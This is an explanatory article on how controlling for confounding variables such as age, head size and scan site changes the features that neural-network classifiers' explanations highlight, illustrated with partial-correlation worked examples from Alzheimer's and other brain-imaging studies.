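# How controlling for confounding variables changes what a classifier's explanations highlight

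## What is being explained, and where a confound enters

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort brain scans into healthy and diseased, or loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which fit a very large number of numerical weights to labelled examples. Nobody can tell from those weights why the network put a given input in a given category, so researchers compute explanations, which score parts of the input by how much they matter or attach names to the network's internal activity. The features that score highest depend on the data used to train the network as well as on the network itself. A variable that affects both the inputs and the category, such as age, is a confound. When an analyst holds a confound fixed, some features can drop out of the ranking, others can appear, and a few can change sign.

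Most of the evidence comes from brain imaging, and Alzheimer's disease is the clearest example. Suppose a group trains a network to tell patients' scans from those of healthy people, and the patients are five and a half years older on average. *AdaptAD* (Lepcha, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this size in OASIS-3, a collection of scans from a long-running study of ageing and Alzheimer's, where the average age is 75.0 for patients and 69.5 for healthy participants. Suppose also that the network separates the two groups well, and that its explanation highlights the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that is important for memory, and the lateral ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. Alzheimer's and ordinary ageing both shrink the hippocampus and enlarge the ventricles, so this explanation would reassure a neurologist even if the network were relying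 on age.

Schultz, Schmitz-Koep and colleagues (2025), in *Lower hippocampal volumes at baseline are associated with higher volume loss*, scanned 182 healthy people with a mean age of 73 and scanned them again almost five years later. The right hippocampus had shrunk by about 1.3% a year and the left by about 1.8%. (The second scan came from a different make of scanner, so part of the loss may be an artefact, but earlier studies that followed people over time found losses of between 0.8% and 2.0% a year.) The ventricles grow with age, and *Aging-related lateral ventricular shape changes and corresponding mechanical loading* (Cunniff and Weickenmeier, 2026) describes this as one of the most prominent shape changes in the ageing brain, and easier to detect on a scan than most other signs of shrinkage. At a loss of 1.3 to 1.8% a year, an age gap of five and a half years would leave the older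 group with hippocampi some 7 to 10% smaller, and with larger ventricles, even without any disease. This estimate is rough because it treats a difference between people as a change within one person. But the difference is large enough that a network could beat chance just by picking up signs of age, and its explanation would highlight the same two regions.

The overlap extends well beyond these two structures. *Disentangling Alzheimer's disease neurodegeneration from typical brain ageing using machine learning* (Hwang, Abdulkadir and colleagues, 2022) lists the middle temporal gyri among the regions whose volume correlates with both age and Alzheimer's. Other regions change with age but look much the same in patients. Where ageing and Alzheimer's affect the same regions, their effects go in the same direction. *Age Correction in Dementia* (Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller, 2011) cites earlier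 work in which a program that estimates age from a scan made people with mild Alzheimer's look ten years older than healthy controls.

A map alone is not enough to identify the process that produced it. Lepcha and colleagues measured how much of their classifier's explanation fell on each region, relative to the region's size. The ventricles received 2.8 times their proportional share in patients and 2.5 times in healthy people, while the hippocampus received 1.7 and 1.5 times. A gap in average age can hardly explain these results, because they trained on a different collection, ADNI, where patients average 75.1 years and healthy participants 74.6. Had they trained on data with the OASIS-3 age gap, that gap might have produced much the same map.

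### Classifiers, latent features and explanations

A classifier takes a list of features as input, such as clinical measurements, regional brain volumes or the brightness of each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), and predicts a target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network for intensive care, where age and existing illnesses are features and death is the target. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output is close to the known target across the training examples, in the hope that it will also be close for new patients.

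A network computes intermediate quantities, called latent features, between its input and its output. No one chooses in advance what each feature will represent. *Confounder-Aware Visualization of ConvNets* (Zhao, Adeli and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual layout for images, in which an encoder turns the image into a fixed-length list of numbers and a predictor turns that list into a score between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's networks, the encoder reduced a brain scan to 4,096 latent features.

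Haufe and colleagues have a point when they complain that the field uses the word "explanation" indiscriminately, because it refers to at least three quite different things.

An attribution score is a number meant to measure how important an input feature is to the model's output. Scores can be global, with one value per feature for the whole model, or local, with a separate value for each input. In the intensive-care example, a global method gives age a single score, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient.

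A saliency map applies the same idea to images, with a value at every pixel or voxel. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the value at voxel *v* is

|∂*s* / ∂*I*ᵥ|,

where *s* is the network's output score and *I*ᵥ is the brightness of the image at that voxel. It measures how far the score would move if the brightness there changed slightly. The vertical bars discard the sign, so a bright patch over the hippocampus means that the score is sensitive to that spot, without showing whether a change there pushes the score towards disease or away from it. Lepcha and colleagues multiply the gradient by the input before taking the absolute value, and average over several noisy copies of the scan to steady the result.

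In labeling by correlation, by contrast, the analyst measures what an output or a latent feature correlates with across many people and names it accordingly. Lepcha and colleagues correlate their network's output, a disease score, with memory tests and clinical ratings, and treat the score as a measure of severity. Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, label latent features instead. They first rewrite a brain-scan network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each scan by a handful of active features. Then they label each feature by the clinical variable it tracks most closely. They object that saliency maps show which voxels influence a prediction but not what concept the network has formed from them.

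A confound can reach attribution scores and saliency maps through training. If age helps to predict the diagnosis, training will favour weights that respond to signs of age, and an accurate map of the network will include those signs. When a feature is labelled by its correlation with a diagnosis, the confound can also enter through the sample of people used to calculate the correlation. Age can distort that correlation even if the network never learned from a diagnosis. Nerrise and colleagues used such a network, trained on unlabelled scans. They warn that without correction nearly every latent feature would look related to Alzheimer's, simply because the features and the diagnosis both correlate with age.

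### Confounds, mediators, colliders and suppressors

A simple causal diagram connects age, Alzheimer's disease and hippocampal volume. One arrow runs from age to volume, since the hippocampus shrinks with age in everyone, and another from age to disease, since age is the main risk factor. A third runs from disease to volume, and this is the effect a neurologist wants to learn about. The raw association between disease and volume mixes this effect with the association that arises because age affects both.

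Age is the confound in this diagram because it influences both the input feature and the target, and so creates, inflates or masks an association between them. Recruitment, like biology, can link age to diagnosis. A study that enrols elderly patients from a clinic and younger volunteers from the community creates this link regardless of how age affects the true risk.

Other variables can sit elsewhere in the diagram, and they need different handling:

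- A mediator lies on the causal path from one quantity to the other, as the death of nerve cells lies between the disease and the shrunken hippocampus.
- A collider is a variable that both quantities cause, such as referral to a specialist if either a diagnosis or a suspicious scan can lead to it, and controlling for it creates an association between them.
- A suppressor has no association with the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

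*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the collider with hospital patients. If people enter hospital because they have disease A or disease B, the two diseases are negatively correlated among patients, but this doesn't mean that A protects against B. Haufe and colleagues illustrate suppressors with a hypothetical disease that depends on blood pressure and is unrelated to age. Normal blood pressure rises or falls with age, so a model can predict the disease more accurately from a reading if it also has the patient's age. Age is a suppressor here but a confound in the Alzheimer's case because its causal relations to the other variables differ.

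Many working definitions of a confounder leave out the direction of causation. Zhao and colleagues call a variable a confounder if it correlates with both the image and the group label, causing a spurious association. These correlations are easy to check, but mediators and colliders can also correlate with both. Chyzhyk and colleagues say that what counts as a confound depends on the question, and that the data do not determine it.

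Age is not the only possible confound. Patients often move more in the scanner than healthy people do, and movement leaves traces in the image, so a supposed marker of disease may largely reflect head motion. The hospital can also be a confound. If one site recruits most of the patients and has its own scanner, a network can score well by recognising the scanner. *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists age, sex, site, scanner type and education among the variables that standard networks may encode along with the disease.

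### What the model uses, and what goes with the disease

People use explanations to answer two questions, often without noticing that there are two. The first is which features this particular network uses to produce its output. The second is which features are related to the target in the world, apart from the confound.

Suppose the score of the network whose patients were older depends on a part of the ventricles that widens with age and has little further connection with Alzheimer's. A saliency map that highlights this part describes the network correctly, but someone who reads it as a picture of the disease misinterprets it. Removing the age-related part may bring the map closer to the anatomy of the disease, but it also makes the map a less complete account of what the network does.

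Controlling for confounders therefore mainly helps answer questions about the world rather than about the model. An auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on age should leave age in and look for its influence. But Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model's weight on a protected attribute such as sex does not by itself show whether the model is exploiting that attribute or subtracting its influence from another input.

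Chyzhyk and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting a disease from interpreting the detector. If patients will also move more during scans when a diagnostic tool is in use, making the tool ignore motion may discard useful information. They recommend removing the confound before training if the aim is to claim a link between brain signals and the disease.

### Three places to apply control

An analyst can intervene at the correlations computed afterwards, at the explanation of a trained model, or at the data and the training.

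The smallest intervention is to change the correlations used to label the network's latent features. Nerrise and colleagues replace raw correlations with partial correlations, which discount whatever age predicts. This requires each person's age but no retraining, so a feature's label may change while the network's computation stays the same.

Zhao and colleagues control for the confound when they explain a trained network's predictions. They test each latent feature for a relation to the confound and block the related features when they trace the score back to the image. This doesn't change the network's predictions or any reliance on age. The resulting map covers only the features with no detected relation to the confound.

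Changing the data or the training to remove a confound produces a different model. Dukart and colleagues used feature-wise regression: at each voxel they estimated how grey matter changes with age, then subtracted the age-related part from every scan before training. They estimated the change in healthy people only, because in patients an apparent effect of age might include some of the effect of the disease. Hwang and colleagues matched their groups, choosing 718 patients and 718 healthy people with similar average ages and a similar balance of the sexes. Zhang and colleagues changed the network so that it divides its latent features into one set for the disease, one for variables such as age and site, and one for individual differences, and the classifier takes only the disease set as input. An explanation computed after any of these steps describes the new model and cannot show what the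 old one was doing. If the removal worked, the features the new model uses should also correspond more closely to the disease.

Chyzhyk and colleagues train a model on the confounded data as usual, then test it on a subset of people chosen so that the target and the confound are unrelated. This check shows whether the model stays accurate when the confound no longer helps predict the target. It does not change any attribution scores, though it is easy to mistake for a way to control the explanation for the confound.

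## How a ranking changes when a third variable is held fixed

Partial correlation needs only three numbers per feature, so a reader can work out its effect on a ranking by hand. Penn State's *Multivariate Conditional Distribution and Partial Correlation*, a lesson from a statistics course, gives the example of blood pressure and cholesterol. Both may depend on age, so it is more useful to ask how they correlate among people of the same age. Few datasets contain enough people of exactly the same age, so partial correlation adjusts for age by fitting straight lines.

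Take a feature *j*, a clinical variable *c* such as diagnosis (1 for patients, 0 for healthy people) and age *a*, and rescale each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best straight-line prediction of the feature from age is then r_ja·*a*, where r_ja is their raw correlation, and the best prediction of the diagnosis is r_ca·*a*. Subtracting these predictions leaves two residuals:

e_j = *j* − r_ja·*a*  and  e_c = *c* − r_ca·*a*.

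Neither residual correlates with age. Their covariance is the average of their product, which multiplies out to

r_jc − r_ja·r_ca − r_ja·r_ca + r_ja·r_ca = r_jc − r_ja·r_ca.

Their variances are 1 − r_ja² and 1 − r_ca². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the partial correlation:

ρ_jc·a = (r_jc − r_ja·r_ca) / (√(1 − r_ja²)·√(1 − r_ca²)).

Nerrise and colleagues use this formula to label latent features. The product r_ja·r_ca is the correlation that the feature and the diagnosis would have if age were the only link between them. The numerator is therefore the observed correlation minus the part that age accounts for, and it alone determines the sign. The denominator is never more than 1, so dividing by it never reduces the numerator's magnitude.

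### Four invented features

Suppose age and diagnosis correlate at 0.50, and four features have the following correlations.

| Feature | Raw correlation with diagnosis | Correlation with age | Expected from age alone | Partial correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.14 |

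By raw correlation, A comes first and C last. With age held fixed, C comes first and A last.

Age accounts for 0.35 of A's 0.40 correlation with the diagnosis, so almost none remains when age is held fixed. B hardly depends on age, so its correlation barely changes, and it overtakes A only because A's correlation falls so far. C decreases with age, and since patients tend to be older, age alone would give it a correlation of −0.25 with the diagnosis. The observed correlation is zero, so something other than age must raise C in patients enough to cancel that effect. D is higher in patients, but by less than their age would predict, so among people of the same age, patients tend to have lower values of D.

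After controlling for age, A's association with the diagnosis disappears, C's appears, and D's changes from positive to negative. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu, 2019) warns that mixing data from different sources can both produce spurious findings and hide real patterns. People tend to worry more about the spurious findings, but an analyst who discards every feature with no raw correlation before controlling for age will miss C.

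B and C have the same numerator, 0.25, but C has the higher partial correlation. Age explains a quarter of the variance in C and only 1% of the variance in B, so the same 0.25 is a larger part of what remains of C. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that the square of a partial correlation is a share of the *remaining* variance. C explains 11% of the variance in diagnosis that age leaves unexplained, which is about 8% of the total variance.

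A change like C's also occurs in Simpson's paradox. In the version that *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* analyses, a treatment has no correlation with death. Sex correlates at 0.16 with death and 0.22 with treatment, so treatment and death become correlated once sex is held fixed. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.04 in magnitude, which is small but detectable in a large enough study.

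If a linear classifier takes one feature and age as inputs, the weight on the rescaled feature is (r_jc − r_ja·r_ca) / (1 − r_ja²). This has the same numerator as the partial correlation, so the weight reaches zero or changes sign exactly where the partial correlation does. For the four features the weights are 0.10, 0.25, 0.33 and −0.16, in the same order of size as the partial correlations. A deep network has no such formula, but it learns from data that contain the same three correlations.

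The arithmetic would be the same if age were a mediator, as MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood note in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000).

### When some of the confound is left behind

The table assumes that the analyst has measured age perfectly. Suppose instead that the dataset contains only a rough proxy, with a reliability of 0.64. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the true quantity, with random error making up the rest. Every correlation with the proxy shrinks by the square root of the reliability, here 0.8. A's correlation with "age" drops from 0.70 to 0.56, and the diagnosis's drops from 0.50 to 0.40. The formula now gives

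(0.40 − 0.56 × 0.40) / (√(1 − 0.56²)·√(1 − 0.40²)) = 0.176 / 0.759 ≈ 0.23.

A falls from 0.40 to only 0.23, whereas proper control would have lowered it to 0.08. B stays at 0.29, C rises only to 0.19, and D is at 0.01. The order is now B, A, C, D. Someone reading this ranking would keep A as a fairly good marker of disease, underrate C, and conclude that D has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days, to illustrate the problem. Across 120 simulated days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. When they repeated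 the simulation 10,000 times, the spurious association persisted after controlling for the ratings in 92% of runs.

More data makes this worse, because the leftover association between the measured variables is real, and a larger sample is more likely to detect it. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate the false-positive rate for a study of 30,000 people in which the confound correlates at only 0.2 with both the feature and the outcome. If the feature and the confound both have a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 76% instead of the nominal 5%. At a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, it is still 25%. Brain-imaging datasets are not usually that large, but those used for commercial classifiers often are.

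A poor measure of age is still worth using, at least in this simple linear setting, as long as the result isn't described as "controlled for age". Westfall and Yarkoni also report that false positives peak at moderate reliability, which can make a mediocre measure of the confound look worse than a useless one. Zoh and colleagues trace this peak to an assumption that the feature and the confound are equally reliable. If both become more reliable together, control improves, but spurious associations also become easier to detect. When Zoh and colleagues varied only the confound's reliability, the leftover correlation fell steadily as the measurement improved.

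Measuring a confound poorly can make a feature look more or less important than it is. It made A look stronger, and C and D weaker. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* finds the same in simulations, where error in the confound can push an estimate away from zero or towards it. The direction depends on whether the confound was inflating the association or masking it.

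An analyst who knows the proxy's reliability can correct for its measurement error by dividing the proxy's correlations by the square root of the reliability before using the formula, which returns A to 0.08. Analysts rarely know the reliability, so Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values. For A, assuming a reliability of 0.8 gives 0.17, and assuming perfect measurement gives 0.23.

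Dates of birth are reliable, but some datasets record age only in bands, and calendar age is a loose measure of how far a brain has aged. Head motion and social background are even harder to measure.

Partial correlation can fail to remove all of a confound's effect if that effect is nonlinear, even when the confound is measured perfectly. For example, a study might include 100 people each aged 65, 75 and 85, with a feature that equals 1 in everyone aged 85 and 0 in everyone else. The disease affects 10% of each younger group and 40% of the oldest. The feature's raw correlation with the diagnosis is 0.35. It should be zero after controlling for age, because the feature cannot separate patients from healthy people of the same age. The partial correlation formula still gives 0.19 because it assumes that age has a linear effect.

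The partial correlation arises here because the adjustment for age uses straight lines. The feature and the disease rate both stay flat and then jump, so both lie above their fitted lines at ages 65 and 85 and below them at 75. The residuals share this bend, which makes them correlated. Adding age squared as a second control variable would fix the problem here, since a curve can pass through the values at all three ages. With real data, the analyst has to guess the shape, or use a flexible curve and have enough people to fit it. Plotting both sets of residuals against age is a quick check, and a bend in both plots suggests that age still accounts for some of the partial correlation.

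### Ranks, and several confounds at once

Many clinical variables are skewed or have a few extreme values, which can dominate an ordinary correlation. Spearman's correlation avoids this by replacing each value with its rank, from lowest to highest, and correlating the ranks. The partial version puts Spearman correlations into the same formula. *Complement and immunoglobulin profiles in ANCA-associated vasculitis with renal involvement*, a clinical study, spells out an equivalent recipe, which is to rank both variables, regress each on the confounds and correlate the residuals. (To match the formula exactly, the confound must be ranked too.)

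Ranking straightens a curve that always rises or always falls, as long as the values are distinct. It doesn't straighten the feature that jumps at 85, because the people aged 65 and 75 have tied ranks, and the partial Spearman correlation is again 0.19. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) argue in *Covariate-adjusted Spearman's rank correlation with probability-scale residuals* that the traditional partial Spearman correlation does not estimate any sensible quantity in the wider population. They instead model each variable's whole distribution given the confound. Each person's residual is the modelled probability of a lower value minus the probability of a higher one, and the partial correlation is the correlation between these residuals. A woman of 80 with an unusually large hippocampus for her age would have a residual close to 1, whatever the units of measurement.

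For several confounds, the analyst regresses the feature and the diagnosis on all of them together and correlates the residuals. The original formula also works one step at a time, with partial correlations in place of raw ones. Suppose that, with age held fixed, feature B correlates at 0.60 with head motion, and head motion correlates at 0.20 with the diagnosis. Then B's partial correlation drops from 0.29 to

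(0.29 − 0.60 × 0.20) / (√(1 − 0.60²)·√(1 − 0.20²)) ≈ 0.22.

The order of the steps doesn't matter, but every correlation in the second step must already have age removed. A common mistake is to remove age from the feature and then regress the result on raw head motion, which still varies with age.

Controlling for each additional confound also reduces precision somewhat. The usual significance test for a partial correlation has *n* − 2 − *k* degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of people and *k* the number of control variables. A study with 20 scanners needs 19 yes-or-no variables to represent them, and losing 19 degrees of freedom matters little with 2,000 people but a good deal with 60. Ferrari and colleagues add that a confound's effect on the data may be hard to capture in a correction, especially when several confounds act together.

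### Many tests, and whether anything changed

Analysts often compare each of a network's many latent features with many clinical variables. The study by Nerrise and colleagues had 161 features and eight variables, which gives 1,288 pairs. If no feature were related to any variable, about 64 pairs would still have *p* < 0.05 by chance. The researchers therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results.

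The standard procedure sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its position divided by the number of tests. The smallest of 1,288 must be below about 0.00004, and the hundredth below 0.0039. The analyst finds the largest *p*-value that meets its limit and accepts it and all smaller ones.

A feature can therefore lose its significance label after control even though its own relation to the disease hasn't changed. Suppose a feature has *p* = 0.003 and ranks hundredth in the list, where it passes. Controlling for age then weakens fifty of the features ahead of it, so that they fall behind it, but leaves its own *p*-value the same. The feature moves up to fiftieth, where the limit is 0.0019, and it loses its label unless a *p*-value further down the list meets its own limit.

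Even with a single test, "no longer significant" doesn't reliably indicate whether an association has changed. Suppose that, in a sample of 100 people, a new feature correlates at 0.21 with the diagnosis (*p* ≈ 0.04) and at 0.10 with age. Controlling for age gives a partial correlation of 0.19 with the diagnosis, which is not significant (*p* ≈ 0.07). A paper might report that the association "disappeared after controlling for age", even though it fell by only about 0.02. The opposite mistake is just as easy with a large sample. Among 10,000 people, feature A's partial correlation of 0.08 would be highly significant, and a paper could report that the association "survived" control even though it lost four-fifths of its size.

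To claim that a correlation changes when a third variable is held fixed, an analyst has to test the difference between the raw and partial correlations or, better, put a confidence interval around it. The two correlations come from the same people and share much of their sampling error, so the usual test for correlations from two separate groups does not apply. Olkin and Finn worked out intervals for this difference in *Correlations redux* (1995). Boik and Haaland (2005), in *Second-Order Accurate Inference on Simple, Partial, and Multiple Correlations*, corrected some of their derivatives and extended the method to non-normal data. In the original worked example, the corrections changed the interval for raw minus partial only slightly, from [−0.0017, 0.0080] to [−0.0018, 0.0073]. Both intervals include zero, so the example gives no firm evidence of a change.

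For the feature whose correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.19, a rough normal-theory interval for the fall runs from −0.07 to 0.12, so it may not have fallen at all. For feature A, with the same 100 people, the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.46, which is good evidence of a real drop. A diagnosis is a yes-or-no variable, not a normally distributed one, so an analyst with real data would do better to use Boik and Haaland's method or to resample the people many times and recompute both correlations for each sample.

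Showing that B has overtaken A requires testing the difference between their two partial correlations. It isn't enough that B is significant after control and A is not. Westfall and Yarkoni examined this shortcut for pairs of equally good predictors. As sample size grew, the rate of false conclusions typically rose to between 50% and 65% before falling again.

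## Which variables should be controlled for

The partial correlation formula works with any third variable, and the result doesn't show whether that variable should have been controlled for. Suppose ventricle volume correlates at 0.30 with an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and a third variable correlates at 0.60 with the volume and 0.50 with the diagnosis. Since 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, the partial correlation between volume and diagnosis is exactly zero, whatever the third variable is.

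If the third variable is age, which widens the ventricles and also raises the risk of the disease, the raw correlation is spurious and the feature should drop out of the ranking. But the third variable might instead be the amount of tissue lost around the ventricles, which expand into the space left when the disease destroys tissue. All three correlations could be the same as before, but controlling for tissue loss would remove a real effect of the disease. More scans wouldn't help, because both causal diagrams fit the data equally well. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* concludes that a mediator can be distinguished from a confound only on conceptual grounds.

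The grounds for choosing control variables have to come from outside the correlations, for example from biology, the order of events or how a study recruited people. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* argues that researchers should propose and defend a causal structure, and observes that they rarely justify their control variables in print. A badly chosen control can make an estimate less accurate than using no control.

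### Colliders and selection

Control can also create an association. Take two independent causes, *x* and *y*, each with variance 1, and let *z* = *x* + *y* + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Then *z* has variance 3 and correlates with each cause at 1/√3, or about 0.58. The raw correlation between *x* and *y* is zero, but their partial correlation given *z* is

(0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5.

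Among people with the same *z*, those with a high *x* tend to have a low *y*, because the total must be the same. The noise weakens this relationship, and without noise the partial correlation would be −1.

Selecting participants by *z* can have the same effect as entering it into a formula. If the variables are normally distributed and a study admits only people whose *z* is above average, *x* and *y* correlate at about −0.27 among the participants. If it admits only the top tenth, the correlation is about −0.38. A memory clinic selects its patients much as the hospital in the earlier example does. Hippocampal damage and depression both cause poor memory, so a classifier trained on the clinic's patients could learn a negative link between the two that doesn't exist outside the clinic.

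*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) offers this kind of bias as a plausible explanation for a well-known puzzle about birth weight. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight the relationship reverses. If a non-smoker's baby has a low birth weight, something other than smoking must have caused it, such as a birth defect, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking.

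Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for a variable fixed before the supposed cause can introduce bias, contrary to a common rule of thumb. Suppose one hidden variable affects *z* and the feature, another affects *z* and the target, and nothing else connects these variables. Then *z* is a collider, and controlling for it creates an association between the feature and the target. This association is often weak. For example, if all four links have a strength of 0.5, the partial correlation is only −0.07. If *z* also affects the target directly, the estimate is biased with or without control, and the causal diagram alone doesn't show which bias is larger.

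Effects of the target are also bad controls. Suppose dementia medication correlates at 0.90 with the diagnosis only because doctors prescribe it to patients, and it has no effect on a given brain region. Holding medication fixed would nearly hold the diagnosis fixed, so the region's correlation with the diagnosis would fall from 0.30 to 0.14.

### Age, head size and social background

Controlling for age makes sense in Alzheimer's research even though age is a risk factor for the disease, because a variable has to influence the target to be a confound. Some people object to controlling for a risk factor, but comparing patients with healthy people of the same age leaves the effect of the disease in place, however strongly age raises the risk.

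Whether to control for age depends on the question. A doctor who wants the most accurate estimate of a patient's risk should use age. Pölsterl and Wachinger (2020), in *Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Unobserved Confounding*, point out that age isn't considered a confounder in a study of age-related mental decline in healthy people. In their causal diagram of Alzheimer's, age influences brain structure and also amyloid and tau, the two proteins that accumulate in the disease. Age is therefore a confounder when studying the disease's effect on the brain, while the disease is a mediator when studying the effect of age.

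Estimating the effect of age from healthy volunteers and subtracting it from patients' scans also removes some of the effect of disease. This happens because some older volunteers have early Alzheimer's pathology without symptoms, so part of the shrinkage that looks like normal ageing is caused by disease. The problem is a good reason to test volunteers for amyloid, but it doesn't justify leaving age uncontrolled.

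Whether to control for head size is harder to decide. Suppose a classifier predicts a person's sex from the volumes of brain regions. Head size (measured as total intracranial volume, or TIV) is a mediator here, because sex influences head size and head size can't influence sex, though papers often list it among the confounds. Men have larger heads on average, and nearly every brain region is larger in a larger head, so without control the explanation may mostly rank regions by how closely their volumes follow head size. But head size is also part of how the two groups differ, and controlling for it means comparing relatively small-headed men with relatively large-headed women, who aren't typical of their groups.

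Even someone who wants only the differences beyond size can get the wrong answer. Cinelli and colleagues describe what happens when a hidden variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose a gene affects head size and the volume of a region, each with a strength of 0.5. Sex affects head size with a strength of 0.6, head size affects the region with a strength of 0.5, and sex has no other effect on the region. Sex and the region then correlate at 0.30, and head size and the region at 0.75. The partial correlation is

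(0.30 − 0.60 × 0.75) / (√(1 − 0.60²)·√(1 − 0.75²)) ≈ −0.28.

After controlling for head size, a region that is larger in men looks larger in women, although sex affects it only through head size. This happens because head size is a collider, meaning that sex and a growth gene both affect it. Among people with the same head size, women are more likely than men to carry the gene, which also enlarges the region.

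Not every feature needs to be controlled for head size. Pölsterl and Wachinger divide regional volumes by total intracranial volume (TIV) but leave cortical thickness alone, because in their diagram TIV affects only volumes. When features are ranked using a single model, each one acts as a control variable for the others. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Causal Regression Analysis* argues that the effect sizes of control variables are unlikely to have a causal interpretation, even when the controls are valid. Controls that justify a causal interpretation of one feature's score may therefore not justify one for the other features in the ranking.

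Researchers studying attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) must also decide whether to control for socioeconomic status. In two cohorts of ten-year-olds, ABCD in the United States (7,961 children) and Generation R in the Netherlands (2,531), children with more symptoms tended to have a smaller cortical surface. After controlling for demographic variables such as age and sex, the patches of cortex showing this association covered 1,110 cm² in ABCD and 445 cm² in Generation R. Also controlling for household income, the mother's education and her age at the birth reduced these areas to 885 and 226 cm², or by 20% and 49%. The average coefficients for whole regions tended to fall by only about 15%, so part of the reduction in area is probably due to patches where the association was no longer statistically significant.

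On balance, controlling for poverty seems justified, because poverty plausibly affects both the developing cortex and the risk of ADHD, and it can lead to attention problems in many ways that need not involve the size of the cortex. If poverty raised the risk only through its effect on the brain, it wouldn't confound the association between brain and symptoms, and controlling for it would just discard real variation in the brain. Another objection is that household income may partly reflect the parents' own ADHD, which children can inherit.

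The case for controlling for IQ is much weaker, though many ADHD studies do it. IQ might influence both brain development and symptoms, lie on the path between them, or be a test score that both affect. In models already adjusted for the mother's mental health and substance use in pregnancy, adding IQ reduced the brain surface associated with symptoms by another 23% in ABCD and 57% in Generation R. Any of these three relationships could produce that reduction.

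### A continuum of shared biology

Another approach places variables on a continuum according to how much biology they share with the features and the target, instead of sorting them into confounds and non-confounds. The worked example predicts hand grip strength from grey matter volume in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 130 candidate confounds. The length of the working week is at one end, since it correlates with grip strength but has no obvious biological connection to it. Bone density and blood pressure are further along, and sex is at the far end because it affects testosterone, which affects muscle growth and therefore grip. Statistical association is a separate axis, since a variable can correlate strongly without sharing any biology, or share biology and barely correlate.

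Removing each variable from the brain features by linear regression gave these results:

| Removed from the brain features | Correlation between predicted and actual grip strength |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 |
| Scan site | 0.64 |
| Age | 0.63 |
| Sex | 0.20 |
| Sex and age | 0.08 |

A model with only age and sex as inputs reached 0.77, and adding grey matter volume didn't improve the score. Age didn't seem to be a problem until sex was removed, so testing confounds one at a time can miss some of them.

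The proposal's main claim is that removing a variable as entangled as sex leaves an artificial remainder that is hard to interpret. That seems too pessimistic in this example. Sex affects both brain volume and muscle, so it is an ordinary confound, and the remainder has a fairly clear meaning: among people of the same sex and age, grey matter volume barely predicts grip strength, at least in a linear model. The warning applies better to variables such as hormones and body fat, which influence each other. But a variable's position on the continuum can't determine whether to control for it, because mediators and confounds can both share much of their biology with the target.

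### Measuring how strongly a variable confounds

Two tools put a number on the strength of a confound, and both need some of the causal questions answered beforehand.

Ferrari and colleagues introduced the Confounding Index to measure how easily a variable can bias a particular classifier. The analyst trains the classifier on a series of datasets in which the variable and the label are first unrelated, then increasingly aligned, until one value of the variable always occurs with one label. The analyst tests each trained model on two sets, one with the same alignment and one with the opposite alignment, and computes the AUC on each, which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. If the model has learned the variable, its AUC rises on the first set and falls on the second. The analyst averages the gap between the two AUCs over all degrees of alignment,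 repeats the procedure with the alignment reversed, and takes the larger average as the index, which ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1.

Ferrari and colleagues applied it to a logistic regression that separated people with autism from controls using 296 measurements from brain scans. Handedness scored 0.01, sex 0.43 and scan site 0.54. Age scored clearly above zero when the groups were only two years apart, and above 0.6 when they were 11 years apart. The low score for handedness suggests that studies restricted to right-handed people may have excluded others unnecessarily.

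The index assumes that the variable doesn't cause the label, which strictly rules out age in Alzheimer's. It also assumes that the analyst has matched the groups on every other important variable, which left only about 150 people for the test of sex. The index is undefined if the AUCs don't rise and fall steadily as the alignment grows. It deliberately ignores how unbalanced the real dataset is, so a high value means that an imbalance would be dangerous, whether or not the dataset has one.

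*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies et al., 2026) takes a treatment and its outcome and estimates how much each background variable contributes to the bias in a simple comparison. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among players who contributed to it jointly. Suppose that comparing treated and untreated patients directly gives a bias of 10 points. Adjusting for age alone leaves 3, adjusting for severity alone leaves 6, and adjusting for both leaves none. Age removes 7 points if it is adjusted for first and 6 if second, so its share is the average, 6.5. Severity removes 4 or 3, so its share is 3.5, and the two shares add up to 10.

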